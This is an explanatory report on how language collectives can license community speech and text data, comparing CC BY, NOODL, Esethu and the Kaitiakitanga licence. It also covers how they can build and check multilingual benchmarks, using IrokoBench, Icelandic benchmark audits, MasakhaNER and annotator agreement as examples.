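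Limiting what data may be used for is harder, because it conflicts with the licences that collectives normally use. CC BY lets anybody use the material for any purpose if they credit the source. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) lists three Masakhane projects that released their data under CC BY and a fourth that used a similar licence, CC BY-SA. If a volunteer promises that only researchers will hear a recording, the collective breaks that promise by publishing it under CC BY. The models released with *WaxalNet* have a similar problem. Their guidelines prohibit surveillance and voice cloning without consent, but most kinds of model are under CC BY, which contains no such ban.

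A project may also need to establish who can consent on behalf of a group. A singer can consent to the use of her own voice, but the song may belong to her clan. The CARE principles for Indigenous data cover such cases. They are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Many researchers already follow the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, but a dataset can meet all four while its speakers have no say in it. CARE is a standard for judging a project, not a licence, so a collective that adopts it still has to choose legal terms.

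A small community can sometimes give a clear answer. Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers, many of whom belong to a WhatsApp community. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes how members of the language group discussed whether AI could speed up Bible translation and decided they needed a corpus. A member built the website, the group's administrators became the reviewers, and 77 translators produced over 12,000 English-Hula sentence pairs.

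Olewale and colleagues rank projects from level 1, where outsiders only consult the community, to level 5, where the community starts, designs and runs the project and controls the data. They put their own project at level 5. That rating seems fair, though it is a self-assessment and the data is stored on a commercial cloud service. The project would be hard to repeat for Hausa or Swahili, which have many millions of speakers in several countries and no chat group whose administrators could speak for all of them.

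### BigScience's plan and the ROOTS corpus

BigScience tried to design a system of consent and control for dozens of languages at once. Its *Information for Data Custodians* invited institutions to become data custodians by providing text, hosting it or both. Data providers had text that was in the public domain or that they held the rights to. Data hosts kept text on a server and controlled access to it. The data modellers were BigScience's own participants, who would train the language model. An umbrella organisation was to coordinate the custodians and modellers with the rights holders, legal scholars and rights advocates.

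BigScience barred direct downloads of data because it did not want data shared in ways it couldn't track. Suppose a national library had digitised a collection of Basque newspapers. It could sign an agreement with a university to host the files, and researchers would accept licence terms before analysing them there. The ban on downloads would also make withdrawal practical, since the library could ask that one host to close access.

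The volunteers assembled the actual corpus, ROOTS, rather differently. It contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2022), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, describe how it came together:

1. Volunteers listed sources for languages they knew, at events organised with Masakhane and other local groups. This produced a catalogue of 252 sources. Volunteers also gathered Arabic datasets and proposed 456 websites.
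2. They copied existing datasets to a shared area on Hugging Face and converted them to a common format.
3. For the websites, they took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They started with 614 site names and got text from 539.
4. They removed menus, advertisements, duplicates and other clutter, and used a visual tool to see what each filter deleted.
5. They added text from OSCAR, a ready-made collection also drawn from Common Crawl.

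Community-selected sources supplied 62% of the final text and OSCAR supplied 38%. The team said it used OSCAR partly because earlier language models relied on web crawls, and leaving out crawled text would have made comparison with those models difficult. It also said the volunteers were about a third short of the text they needed to make the best use of their computing time.

People who knew the languages influenced ROOTS, and native speakers set the filters for the 13 OSCAR languages, which removed between 5.2% (Basque) and 48.8% (Bengali) of the documents in each language. But volunteers who recommended websites did not obtain the owners' permission by doing so, nor did filtering out spam and pornography, and the pages came from an archive rather than from the owners. The team also removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar identifiers from the OSCAR text, which reduces the harm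 to people who never agreed to be in it.

Even the simplest licence rule went wrong because a bug made the code collection keep only files under the GPL, a family of free software licences.

The release also fell short of the plan. BigScience put a large part of ROOTS on Hugging Face instead of distributing it across a network of hosts, and gave access to people who committed to its ethical charter. When Laurençon and colleagues published their paper, they were still working on a release strategy that would respect each source's licence.

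BigScience had too little time to negotiate with hundreds of rights holders, and nobody who could sign agreements with them. A smaller corpus would have been easier to clear, but the volunteers would have trained a weaker model. They also had little African text to begin with. Languages native to sub-Saharan Africa account for 0.4 gigabytes of the roughly 1,340 gigabytes of natural-language text, or 0.03%, while English makes up 30% of the whole corpus.

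### Choosing an ordinary open licence

Creative Commons offers standard licence terms that dataset makers can combine. BY requires users to credit the source. SA, or share-alike, requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence. NC prohibits commercial use, and ND prohibits sharing adapted versions. Makers who choose CC0 give up their rights as far as the law allows.

Some of these terms are incompatible. Van Gassen points out that nobody can publish a dataset that merges CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC data, because CC BY-SA requires that commercial use stay open and CC BY-NC forbids it. A collective that wants a single test in 20 languages may therefore have to publish it in parts. SEACrowd's dataloaders avoid this by having each user download the datasets from their original sources, but they stop working for any dataset whose source goes offline.

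Funders often choose a dataset's licence. Tarkowski (2026) reports in *noodl* that, according to Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, funders typically require CC0 for African datasets. Okorie also found in workshops that many people in NLP used open licences without fully understanding them.

Okorie and Omino argue that offering data to everyone on the same licence terms produces unequal results. In their story, four African researchers build a labelled corpus in 20 languages and release it under CC0 because their funder chose that licence. A global technology company turns the corpus into a translation tool that the schools and start-ups that contributed can't afford. Okorie and Omino drew on conversations with people in the field between 2019 and 2024, but they don't name a real company or dataset. The story is good evidence of what dataset makers fear, but it doesn't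 show how often such cases occur.

Creative Commons, which has worked with major research funders to standardise on CC BY or CC0, takes the complaint seriously. Its *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* reports that researchers now want the organisation to support community-driven alternatives where its licences fall short.

### Four alternatives

Te Hiku Media, a Māori media organisation in New Zealand, based the Kaitiakitanga licence on the idea of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. It is a family of licences with slightly different terms for each product. Under Te Hiku Media's terms for Rongo, a pronunciation app, the organisation becomes the guardian of any recordings that users share. It may use them to improve its pronunciation and speech recognition models, but only for purposes that fit Māori customs and the revival of the language.

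Kukutai (2024) reports that developers may not use Te Hiku's speech tools for surveillance, tracking or building Māori corpora. The terms for Kaituhi, another of its tools, also bar users from using it to build Māori language models. An organisation that uploads its own data remains its guardian. Te Hiku calls the text a "living license" and expects to change it.

A guardian can weigh circumstances that a standard licence can't anticipate, but applicants can't predict the decision and someone has to handle every request. In *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, Te Hiku gives priority to Indigenous communities and organisations that support them. With Te Hiku's permission, a New Zealand government lab adopted the licence as the default for Māori cultural content. The lab embeds the terms in each image, report or video so that people don't lose track of them, according to Digital.govt.nz's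 *Sharing cultural content made with the lab*.

**NOODL.** Okorie and Omino led the work on the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which they launched in Senegal in September 2024. It keeps the form of a standard licence but sets different conditions for different users. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* goes through the main clauses:

- *Users.* The easier terms are for citizens and residents of developing countries, which Tarkowski explains as any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income.
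- *Permission.* These users may use, change and share the data for free, within developing countries. The grant is irrevocable.
- *Credit and sharing.* They must keep the makers' names on the data and publish adapted versions under the same or a compatible licence. Before sending data to a richer country, they must check where the recipient is.
- *Benefits.* Users elsewhere must pay or provide some other benefit before they use the data. The makers decide what they want, which could be money, computing time, training or a share in the work.
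- *Termination.* Users who break the terms lose their rights automatically but get them back if they fix the problem within 30 days. If a country becomes too rich to qualify, its users have five years to adjust.

Under NOODL's benefits clause, a foreign company's duty begins when it uses the dataset. This closes a gap in ordinary share-alike licences, where the duty begins with publication. A company can train a model on a dataset and sell access to the model without ever publishing the dataset, so the share-alike duty may never apply.

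The position of local businesses is much less clear. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside those countries, and CIPIT's summary says the same. On this reading, a Kenyan company could train a voice assistant on Kenyan speech but not sell it in Kenya, which would be odd for a licence meant to help local firms. Tarkowski interprets the legal text differently and finds no general restriction on commercial use, so a start-up would need legal advice or a clearer licence to know what it may do.

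The definition of a user also causes problems in borderline cases. A Kenyan doctoral student living in London may not qualify for the easier terms, while a large Chinese AI company does, because China is not a high-income country. Tarkowski thinks American and Chinese companies should face the same terms.

**Esethu.** Lelapa AI, an African research lab, modelled its Esethu licence on NOODL but separated users in Africa from users everywhere else, because power also differs greatly between developing countries. Chinese developers, American developers and a volunteer in Laos therefore all fall into the same group.

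**The Mozilla Data Collective** is a platform where communities can share datasets while keeping ownership and control. Olewale and colleagues describe its contributors as stewards who govern how others license and use their data. Communities can use the platform with any of the licences above. It hosts the first NOODL dataset, DhoNam, a corpus of Dholuo speech from Kenya.

DhoNam is also the best example so far of speakers choosing their own terms. The dataset is in Dholuo, which has about 5 million speakers. Lilian Wanzare's team at Maseno University ran workshops where the people who had helped make the dataset designed the rules for sharing it and chose the NOODL licence. The licence's makers also promote a "split sheet", on which contributors agree at the start on each person's share of the work. This could make it easier to divide any benefits later.

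### One dataset, three requests

Imagine that a cooperative of Dholuo speakers near Kisumu has recorded 100 hours of speech. A village school wants the recordings for a free reading app. A start-up in Kisumu wants to train a voice assistant on them and sell it to farmers nearby. A frontier developer in California wants to add them to the training data for its next model.

| Terms | Village school | Kisumu start-up | Californian developer |
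|---|---|---|---|
| CC BY | Free, with credit | Free, with credit | Free, with credit |
| A licence modelled on Kaitiakitanga | Cooperative decides, probably yes | Cooperative decides, perhaps with conditions | Cooperative decides, probably no |
| NOODL | Free, with credit and share-alike | Free to train, but local sales are in doubt | Must provide a benefit before use |
| Esethu | Terms for African users | Terms for African users | Terms for everyone else |
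| Mozilla Data Collective | Whatever terms the cooperative picks | Whatever terms the cooperative picks | Whatever terms the cooperative picks |

Under CC BY, the developer, the start-up and the school can all start using the cooperative's recordings immediately, and the cooperative may never find out that the developer used them. The developer has far more computing power than the start-up, so it will probably have a working Dholuo product first, which might ruin the start-up. But if the developer's model is cheap and good, the school could get a better reading app than it could have built.

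Under NOODL, the developer has to talk to the cooperative first. The developer could offer a fee or free access to the finished model for local schools, or could decide that 100 hours of Dholuo are not worth a negotiation and leave the language out. The cooperative's bargaining position depends on how much the developer wants the data, and commercial demand is probably small for most low-resource languages.

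A guardian could approve the start-up's request on condition that farmers in the cooperative get the assistant for free. This may be the most sensible result for everyone in the example, but it requires people with the time and authority to negotiate.

### Refusing, withdrawing and enforcing

CC BY and NOODL licences are irrevocable, so speakers who change their minds can't cancel permissions that others already have. A guardian who keeps the recordings can refuse new requests and delete files, but this doesn't affect models already trained on them. Removing one speaker's influence from a large model generally means retraining it, which no developer is likely to do for a single recording. A collective that promises a right to withdraw should therefore tell speakers when that right runs out.

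NOODL designers Okorie and Omino admit that once a dataset is public, its makers may be unable to trace people who break the terms or take action against them. They propose that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers. Tarkowski also considers enforcement an open question and says NOODL's benefit-sharing rules need more detail and examples. Only one dataset used the licence in April 2026, and he reports no case of a foreign company providing a benefit under it. His reservations are more credible because Mozilla, which commissioned his review, also supported NOODL's development.

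The law may weaken restrictive licences further. If training on copyrighted text is fair use in the United States, an American developer that finds the cooperative's files on a public website may not need a licence. The exceptions that would have helped Masakhane use JW300 would also help a large company ignore NOODL. A community that wants to bargain is safer if it keeps the files behind a login and makes each user sign an agreement, because a court can enforce a contract even where copyright gives no protection. BigScience's network of hosts followed this reasoning, which is also why it would have been expensive to run.

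JW300 is an awkward precedent for both sides. Supporters of open data can point out that dozens of African languages lost their main source of translated text because a rights holder refused permission. Supporters of community control want speakers to have that same power to refuse. They can answer that a religious publisher and a language community have different claims, but a refusal from either leaves researchers without the data.

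Open release is especially useful for evaluation because a researcher in Jakarta, for example, can download a test, run it on a new model and check somebody else's score without asking permission. If each test in a 20-language benchmark requires its own negotiation, few people will run all of them, and a developer can use the negotiations as an excuse to run none. However, developers may train their models on public test items, which makes the scores unreliable.

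The two sides may disagree less about tests than about training data. A company that only measures how badly its model understands Dholuo takes little from the speakers and produces information they can use, whereas one that trains on 100 hours of their speech gets something it can sell. The cooperative could let anybody use a small set of recordings for evaluation, free of charge, and bargain over the rest. Neither CC BY nor NOODL distinguishes evaluation from training, so the cooperative would have to do so in its own agreement.

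## Choosing what to test: translated or locally written questions

Once a collective has cleared the rights to its material, it has to decide what to ask the models. It can build a translated benchmark from existing questions, usually English ones, or a natively authored benchmark from items that people first wrote or collected in the language tested.

Translators can cover many languages quickly, and researchers can compare the scores because every language gets the same questions. But the questions keep their English topics and often sound unnatural. Local writers can ask about things speakers care about, in words speakers would use. They usually work more slowly, though, and a score on Yoruba questions is hard to compare with a score on different questions in Khmer.

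Tests of natural language inference show the difference in scale. In these tests, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. XNLI, which translators made from English sentences, has 75,000 test items in 15 languages. IndoNLI, which uses Indonesian sources, has 5,200 items in one language, and its Vietnamese counterpart has 3,000. *SEA-NLI* also reproduces an XNLI item in which the English sentence "I'll hurry over that part" was translated into Thai as something like "I will hurry off into that part".

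### One question in Yoruba, two ways

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a popular set of English multiple-choice questions that American students gathered from free online sources. Suppose it included the question "How many senators represent each state?", with the options 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the stored answer 2. The question doesn't name the country, which would be unnecessary on an exam in Ohio.

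A translator might render "How many senators represent each state?" as "Aṣòfin àgbà mélòó ló ń ṣojú ìpínlẹ̀ kọ̀ọ̀kan?" The translation is faithful, but the expected answer is still the American one, two. Most Yoruba speakers live in Nigeria, where each state has three senators. A model that answers three, as a Nigerian would, is marked wrong, and a proofreader who checks only the grammar will not notice the problem.

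The translator could add "ní Amẹ́ríkà" (in America), which makes the question fair but turns it into a test of American civics. Changing the answer to 3 would suit Nigerian users better, but then the Yoruba and English tests would no longer measure the same knowledge.

A local author might instead write "Bàbá ra ọkọ́ tuntun. Kí ni ó fẹ́ fi ṣe?" (Father bought a new hoe. What does he want to do with it?) The options include tilling the farm and driving to Ibadan. *Ọkọ́* means a hoe, but *ọkọ̀*, with a different tone mark, means a vehicle, so a model that ignores the marks could easily choose driving to Ibadan.

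| Version | Right answer | What it tests | Comparable with English? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation | 2 | Whether the model assumes an American setting | Only on paper |
| Translation with "in America" | 2 | Reading Yoruba, American civics | Yes |
| Version rewritten for Nigeria | 3 | Reading Yoruba, Nigerian civics | Roughly |
| New question about the hoe | Tilling the farm | Reading Yoruba tone marks | No |

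The question about the hoe would be pointless in English or Hausa, where nobody would confuse the two words. A test with 500 such questions could show a lot about a model's Yoruba but not whether its Yoruba is better than its Hausa. It could also miss how people use the model, since many Yoruba speakers type without tone marks.

### IrokoBench: the same questions in 17 languages

Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024), many of whom belong to Masakhane, chose translated questions for *IrokoBench* and took some care over them. They hired professional translators for parts of three English tests: 600 sentence pairs from XNLI, 250 school maths problems from MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) and 500 questions from MMLU. The translators also translated some practice examples, which these counts exclude.

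The benchmark covers 17 African languages, but Vai is only in the maths test, and the published averages leave it out. The paper still gives the number of languages as 16 in places, as in its first version.

To avoid questions like the one about senators, the team kept five MMLU subjects that it believed were culturally neutral: elementary mathematics, high-school geography, high-school microeconomics, international law and "global facts". But it took equal numbers of sentence pairs from all ten of XNLI's source categories, which include the American magazine *Slate* and texts about the September 11 attacks.

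The translation took about two months. Translating a set of 1,020 XNLI items cost $355.86 in Nigeria and $549.78 in South Africa, or roughly 35 and 54 cents per item. Translators of Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French, so the team first had the MMLU questions translated from English into French. Any mistake in the French could end up in all three languages.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had the best overall average of the 16 language models that the team prompted. These are its scores, as percentages, when it got the questions in each language:

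| Test | English | Average of 16 | Swahili | Yoruba | Lingala | Ewe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 89.2 | 64.3 | 71.5 | 64.5 | 32.7 | 45.0 |
| MMLU questions | 87.4 | 60.0 | 77.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 33.6 |
| Maths problems | 84.0 | 52.6 | 78.8 | 62.0 | 51.2 | 8.8 |

Across the three tests, GPT-4o averaged 86.9 in English and 59.0 in the African languages, a gap of about 28 points. Developers have since replaced these models, so the size of the gap is out of date, but the comparison still shows how translated questions can help explain a low score. GPT-4o solved 84% of the maths problems in English, so it could do most of the maths. Its 8.8% on the same problems in Ewe must come from its poor Ewe, a poor translation, or both. If local teachers had written a separate set of Ewe problems, a low score could also have meant that their problems were harder.

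The team tried to rule out poor translation with a program that estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Most sentences in 13 of the language pairs scored between 0.7 and 1. Lingala, Twi and Wolof averaged about 0.5, but the program's model had not been trained on these languages, so the low scores are weak evidence of poor translation.

The Lingala sentence pairs look broken. With three possible answers, guessing would score about 33%, and all five models with detailed results scored between 32% and 34%. They did no better when a machine translated the Lingala into English first. Yet GPT-4o got 61% on the Lingala MMLU questions, so it could evidently handle some Lingala. The most likely explanation is a mix-up in the data, such as sentences paired with the wrong partners or labels. Adelani and colleagues don't discuss it in their main results. Leaving Lingala out would raise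 GPT-4o's average on this test from 64.3 to 66.4, which hardly changes the overall finding, but the Lingala scores would have badly misled anyone interested in that language.

The team also machine-translated the other tests back into English before giving them to the models. This raised the average maths score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, from 24.6% to 45.6%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 52.6% to 42.6%. Many of Llama's errors on the untranslated problems therefore came from difficulty with the language rather than the maths.

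Some of the MMLU questions may not resemble anything that speakers of African languages would ask. The team explains that African schools teach many of these subjects only in English or French, which makes technical questions very hard to translate. GPT-4o got 98% of the microeconomics questions right in English but 19% in Wolof, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A Senegalese student who learned economics in French would probably ask about it in French too. The team accepts that questions originally written in African languages would have been better, but values the ability to compare the same sentences across languages.

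### What happens when nobody checks the translation

Machine translation is much cheaper than professional translators, and many test makers rely on it. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, examined 12 tests used for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated a random sample of items from each test as valid, flawed, or severely flawed.

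No rater judged any of 250 items valid in a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. In the machine-translated MMLU, fewer than 10% of the items in a small sample were valid. The raters found no severely flawed items in WinoGrande-IS, another test of everyday reasoning, which people translated and adapted for Iceland.

Two groups used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to translate ARC, a set of American school science questions. In the version on EuroEval, a leaderboard for European languages, 20% of the sampled items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In the version by Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. The choice of model can't explain this difference, but the instructions it was given might.

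Miðeind's version of ARC replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, apparently on instruction. This usually helps, but it turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about the process named after him. One item in EuroEval's published data consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" written 399 times. Another ARC question is about why Nevada gets so little rain, which would be an odd thing to ask an Icelandic pupil even if the translation were perfect.

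A promise of human translation is not always reliable either. The paper introducing Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, states that no machine translation was used. In the Icelandic part, however, one list of countries includes *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird, where the right answer is the country Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that some translators used machine translation without saying so. A collective that hires translators could catch this by having another speaker of the language read a sample before it pays for the rest.

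The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The raters often disagreed about the HellaSwag, MMLU and EuroEval ARC items, although for HellaSwag they disagreed only about how bad the items were. They also knew which tests came from a machine, which may have made them stricter. The study did not measure whether the errors change which model ranks first. A test with many bad items can still rank models correctly if the errors lower every model's score equally.

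Icelandic has far more digital text than Ewe or Wolof, so the same method would probably have done worse in those languages at the time. Newer models presumably translate better, but a team still needs someone who reads the language to find out how much better.

Original Icelandic text doesn't guarantee a good test either. ScaLA tests whether models can tell if a sentence is grammatical. Its makers took sentences from sources that include parliamentary transcripts, then deleted or swapped words to make ungrammatical ones. The transcripts contain notes such as "Forseti hringir" (Speaker rings), which record the bell rung to stop a politician speaking. ScaLA counts a sentence with this note in the middle as correct Icelandic. Some sentences it labels ungrammatical are still correct after losing a word. Its makers checked a sample of the altered sentences, but only in Danish.

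Some test designs don't suit a particular language. GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias in tools that rate translations, needs pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of an occupation. An earlier study of 394 Icelandic occupation words found that 381 are masculine, and Icelanders generally use them for women too. The language model that wrote the pairs made up feminine forms. An Icelandic speaker could have pointed out the problem before anyone generated data, so collectives have good reason to involve speakers in choosing the task as well as translating it.

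### MasakhaNER: labels on local news

Masakhane members had already used locally written text in Adelani, Abbott and colleagues' *MasakhaNER* (2021). It tests named entity recognition, in which a model finds the names in a text and sorts them into people, places and organisations, and it also includes dates. Search engines and voice assistants need this ability, and a system trained only on English names will miss many African ones.

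The team collected news in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Luganda, Luo, Nigerian Pidgin, Swahili, Wolof and Yoruba. Volunteers from the regions the news came from labelled about 900 to 3,200 sentences per language. They were unpaid, but all became co-authors. For five of the ten languages, the text came from the African services of the BBC, Voice of America or Deutsche Welle, so the topics were local but the editors often worked for foreign broadcasters.

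The task differs between languages, as one sentence from BBC Pidgin about the Emir of Kano giving a turban to a man named Zhang shows. In the ten versions of the sentence, the team counted six spellings of "Nigeria". Kano becomes *Kánò* in Yoruba. Amharic script has no capital letters, so a model that has learned to look for capitals can't use them there. Igbo, Wolof and Yoruba write out the number 18 in words, which makes the date longer.

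Developers who lack training data in a language often train a model on English examples and hope that the skill carries over. With labelled data in ten languages, the team could also test this practice. Researchers measure the result with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls if the model misses names or marks words that aren't names. A model trained on about 14,000 English sentences averaged 37 on six African languages for which it had no labelled examples. One trained on about 1,900 Hausa sentences averaged 53, and one trained on Swahili did almost as well.

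*MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to 20 African languages and tried 42 training languages. Training on the best other language for each African language gave an average F1 score of 71.3, compared with 56.9 for training on English. The difference was much larger for isiXhosa, where training on isiZulu gave 83.7 and training on English gave 24.5. Both isiXhosa and isiZulu put a prefix before a name and capitalise the letter after it, as in "isiXhosa", which probably causes errors in a model that learned capitalisation from English.

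The 14-point advantage somewhat overstates the gain a developer could expect, because the team picked the best source language after seeing the results. A developer without a test in the target language would have to guess. When the team used a program to predict the best source from features such as geographic distance and shared names, the average was 64.2, about 7 points above English. African languages as a group averaged 57.3 as sources, barely more than English, and the best source for Swahili was German, by less than a point. A well-chosen neighbouring language therefore beats English, often by a lot, but an African language chosen at random may not.

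MasakhaNER 2.0 also uses less locally written text than the first version. The team couldn't find enough original news in 11 of the 20 languages, so it used human translations of English or French articles. Luganda, Luo, Wolof and Nigerian Pidgin had original news in the first version but translated news in the second. Even a collective committed to local text may fall back on translation when it needs more languages and longer tests.

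Translation seems to have done limited damage. Adelani and colleagues noticed no serious problems with the translated sentences, and more than half of the names in the whole dataset relate to Africa. Models trained on the new data scored 67.6 on the old Luo test, compared with 80.0 for models trained on the old data. But scores for Hausa, which had original news in both versions, fell by nearly as much, so translation is probably not the main reason. The Yoruba news also needed work, since native speakers had to add its missing tone marks.

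Local labels can be cheap if the text already exists. For the second version, annotators earned $10 an hour and labelled about 200 sentences an hour. At that rate, having three people each label 10,000 sentences takes 150 hours in total and costs $1,500, not counting coordinators and training. The team found that a model trained on 500 labelled sentences, about two and a half hours' work, usually did about as well as one trained on the best borrowed language. Writing good exam questions from scratch is slower, so collectives that want local material at low cost might start with tasks that only need labels.

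### Do local questions test the language?

A local question can still mainly test facts. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) tested six versions of three open models on MT-AIME24, a translated maths test, and INCLUDE, which uses questions from regional sources. The ranking on MT-AIME24 closely matched the ranking on an English maths test, with a correlation of 0.94, where 1 means identical rankings. The ranking on INCLUDE was also close to the one on an English knowledge test, with a correlation of 0.83.

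In Bengali and Chinese, more than 96% of one model's mistakes on INCLUDE came from not knowing a fact rather than from misreading the question. INCLUDE scores are also hard to compare across languages. If the German questions are about driving licences and the French ones are about something else, a higher score in German could mean that the model knows German better or just that it knows more about driving.

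These results are evidence against the idea that local sourcing alone makes a good language test, though weaker evidence for the languages that collectives work on. Strong models read Chinese well, so only knowledge separates them, but this may not be true for Ewe. The three researchers also compared both tests with user votes on the website LMArena and found almost no relationship, but they had only six data points and seven languages, all well resourced.

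Skorobogat and colleagues propose a test that needs neither local authors nor translators. A model translates an English passage into another language, or through several, and back into English. A language model acting as judge then compares the two English texts. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 on well-resourced languages and below 50 on low-resource ones. The test is cheap and easy to extend, but the passages come from English, and no speaker of the other languages has to read the translations in between. A collective could use it to find out where a model fails badly, but it can't show whether the model can answer any questions about the people who speak the language.

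Chomphooyod and colleagues tried to combine local topics with comparable scores. Their test covers eight Southeast Asian countries and gives each item in both a local language and English. In one item, Dan buys a Golden Pillow, which is a variety of durian, from a Thai fruit stall, and the question is whether he bought bedding. A model that answers correctly in English but not in Thai probably has a problem with Thai, while one that fails in both presumably lacks knowledge of the fruit.

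To make the items quickly, the team had GPT-5.2 draft them from Wikipedia topics on subjects such as food, clothing and politics. The team then threw out the items that two simple programs could solve and had the model write new ones. Twenty-seven annotators from the eight countries reviewed the results, changing 8.9% of the labels and flagging 1.5% of the items for quality problems. The final test had 2,160 items.

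This is a sensible compromise, but the items are still skewed toward things described on Wikipedia. The selection also makes the scores hard to interpret. The team kept the items that the two programs got wrong, which probably include mislabelled items as well as hard ones, so the annotators' corrections matter a great deal. Because the team filtered for difficulty, a low score doesn't show that models understand Southeast Asia worse than the West. Showing that would require a Western test filtered the same way.

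### Which route most tests take

The audit of 51 benchmarks by Uppadhyay and colleagues shows how common each approach is. They found the benchmarks through papers, leaderboards and community collections. They used Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, to extract from each paper which languages the dataset covers, whether it is translated, and whether it reflects local culture. The model also supplied a passage as evidence, and people checked its answers.

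Many benchmarks reuse the same datasets, so the team counted each combination of dataset and language once. The 51 benchmarks contain 242 different datasets. Of the combinations, 56% are translated, 36% were originally written in the language tested and 8% are partly adapted. Of the datasets themselves, 53% are original and 35% are translated. The shares differ because a translated dataset tends to cover many more languages. A test translated into 50 languages adds 50 combinations, compared with one for a Vietnamese test written in Vietnam.

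The audit also shows that low-resource languages are tested on few kinds of task. For class 0 languages, translation makes up 29% of the combinations, and sentiment or other classification another 25%. Coding, safety and instruction following account for about 1% each. A model could therefore do well on every test available in such a language and still be unable to follow a simple request in it.

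The figures on translation warrant some caution. The team describes IrokoBench and AfroBench as natively authored and cites them to explain why sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of original material. But IrokoBench is a translation, according to its abstract, and AfroBench (2023) reuses existing datasets, including MasakhaNER, and some of its material originated in English.

It isn't clear whether the mistake is only in the text or also in the data. IrokoBench has about 50 of the 543 combinations of dataset and language for sub-Saharan Africa. If the team counted all of them as native, the region's native share is about 9 points too high, and the worldwide translated share of 56% is slightly too low. Correcting these figures would not change the conclusion that most multilingual testing uses translated questions.

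Translated tests are most common in the languages where translations are hardest to check. Only about 20% of the combinations for class 0 languages are natively authored, compared with about 40% for class 5. Class 0 languages also have the weakest machine translation and the fewest professional translators. If the English original leaks into a model's training data, it can also inflate the model's score on the translated test. A few hundred labelled sentences from a local radio station would often be the only original test in a class 0 language.

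## Checking the labels and scoring the models

Once a collective has its questions, someone has to supply the correct answers. This is easy for school maths, but deciding whether a tweet is insulting or a translation is accurate takes judgement. If a stored answer is wrong, the test marks correct responses as incorrect. Test makers therefore often ask two or more annotators to label the same items separately, then measure how much they agree.

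### Agreement and what it can't show

A simple percentage overstates this inter-annotator agreement, because two people who label at random will sometimes pick the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Suppose two people label 100 Hausa tweets as positive or negative:

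| | Second annotator: positive | Second annotator: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: positive | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator: negative | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 75 of the 100 tweets, so observed agreement is 0.75. The first annotator chose "positive" 60% of the time and the second 55%, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the tweets. They would both choose "negative" for 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.49.

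The correction matters most when one label is rare. If each annotator marks 10 of 100 tweets as hateful but they agree on only five of those, they still agree on 90 tweets overall, because most tweets are harmless. Chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44, lower than in the first example despite the higher percentage agreement.

A low kappa can result from a careless annotator, unclear instructions, or differences in dialect among the annotators. In Portugal and Mozambique, *rapariga* is an ordinary word for a girl, but in much of Brazil it is an insult. An annotator from Maputo and one from Recife could label the same tweet differently without either being wrong. If a project settles such cases by majority vote, the labels will reflect the dialect with more annotators.

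Marivate objects to this practice, arguing that treating disagreement as noise erases real variation in how people use a language. A team can check for such variation by calculating kappa separately for pairs of annotators from the same region and pairs from different regions. If agreement is high within regions and low between them, dialect is a likely cause. The team could then keep both labels or state which variety it is testing.

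Outsiders can rarely do this check, because they don't know who the annotators were. In the audit of 51 benchmarks, Uppadhyay and colleagues found that only 8 report annotator demographics such as origin or education, and 17 disclose anything about pay. Pay affects quality as well as fairness, since annotators paid a small sum per item have a reason to hurry. For sub-Saharan Africa, native speakers annotated about 45% of dataset-language pairs, but the documentation for many of the others doesn't show whether they did.

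A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two people following the same bad instructions will make the same mistakes. Two translators who both paste their sentences into Google Translate will agree almost perfectly, even where its translations are wrong.

### The errors in FLORES

Something like this may have happened with the Hausa part of FLORES, one of the most widely used translation tests. Its makers had English sentences from Wikipedia translated into 101 languages, and later into more than 200. For the first version, reviewers rated a 20% sample of each language's translations out of 100, and 90 was a passing score.

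Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, had volunteers compare the translations with the English originals. The volunteers were native speakers, a mix of students and researchers in computing and linguistics. FLORES has two public parts, one for developing translation systems and one for testing them, and the volunteers corrected this many sentences in each:

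| Language | Development part (997 sentences) | Test part (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
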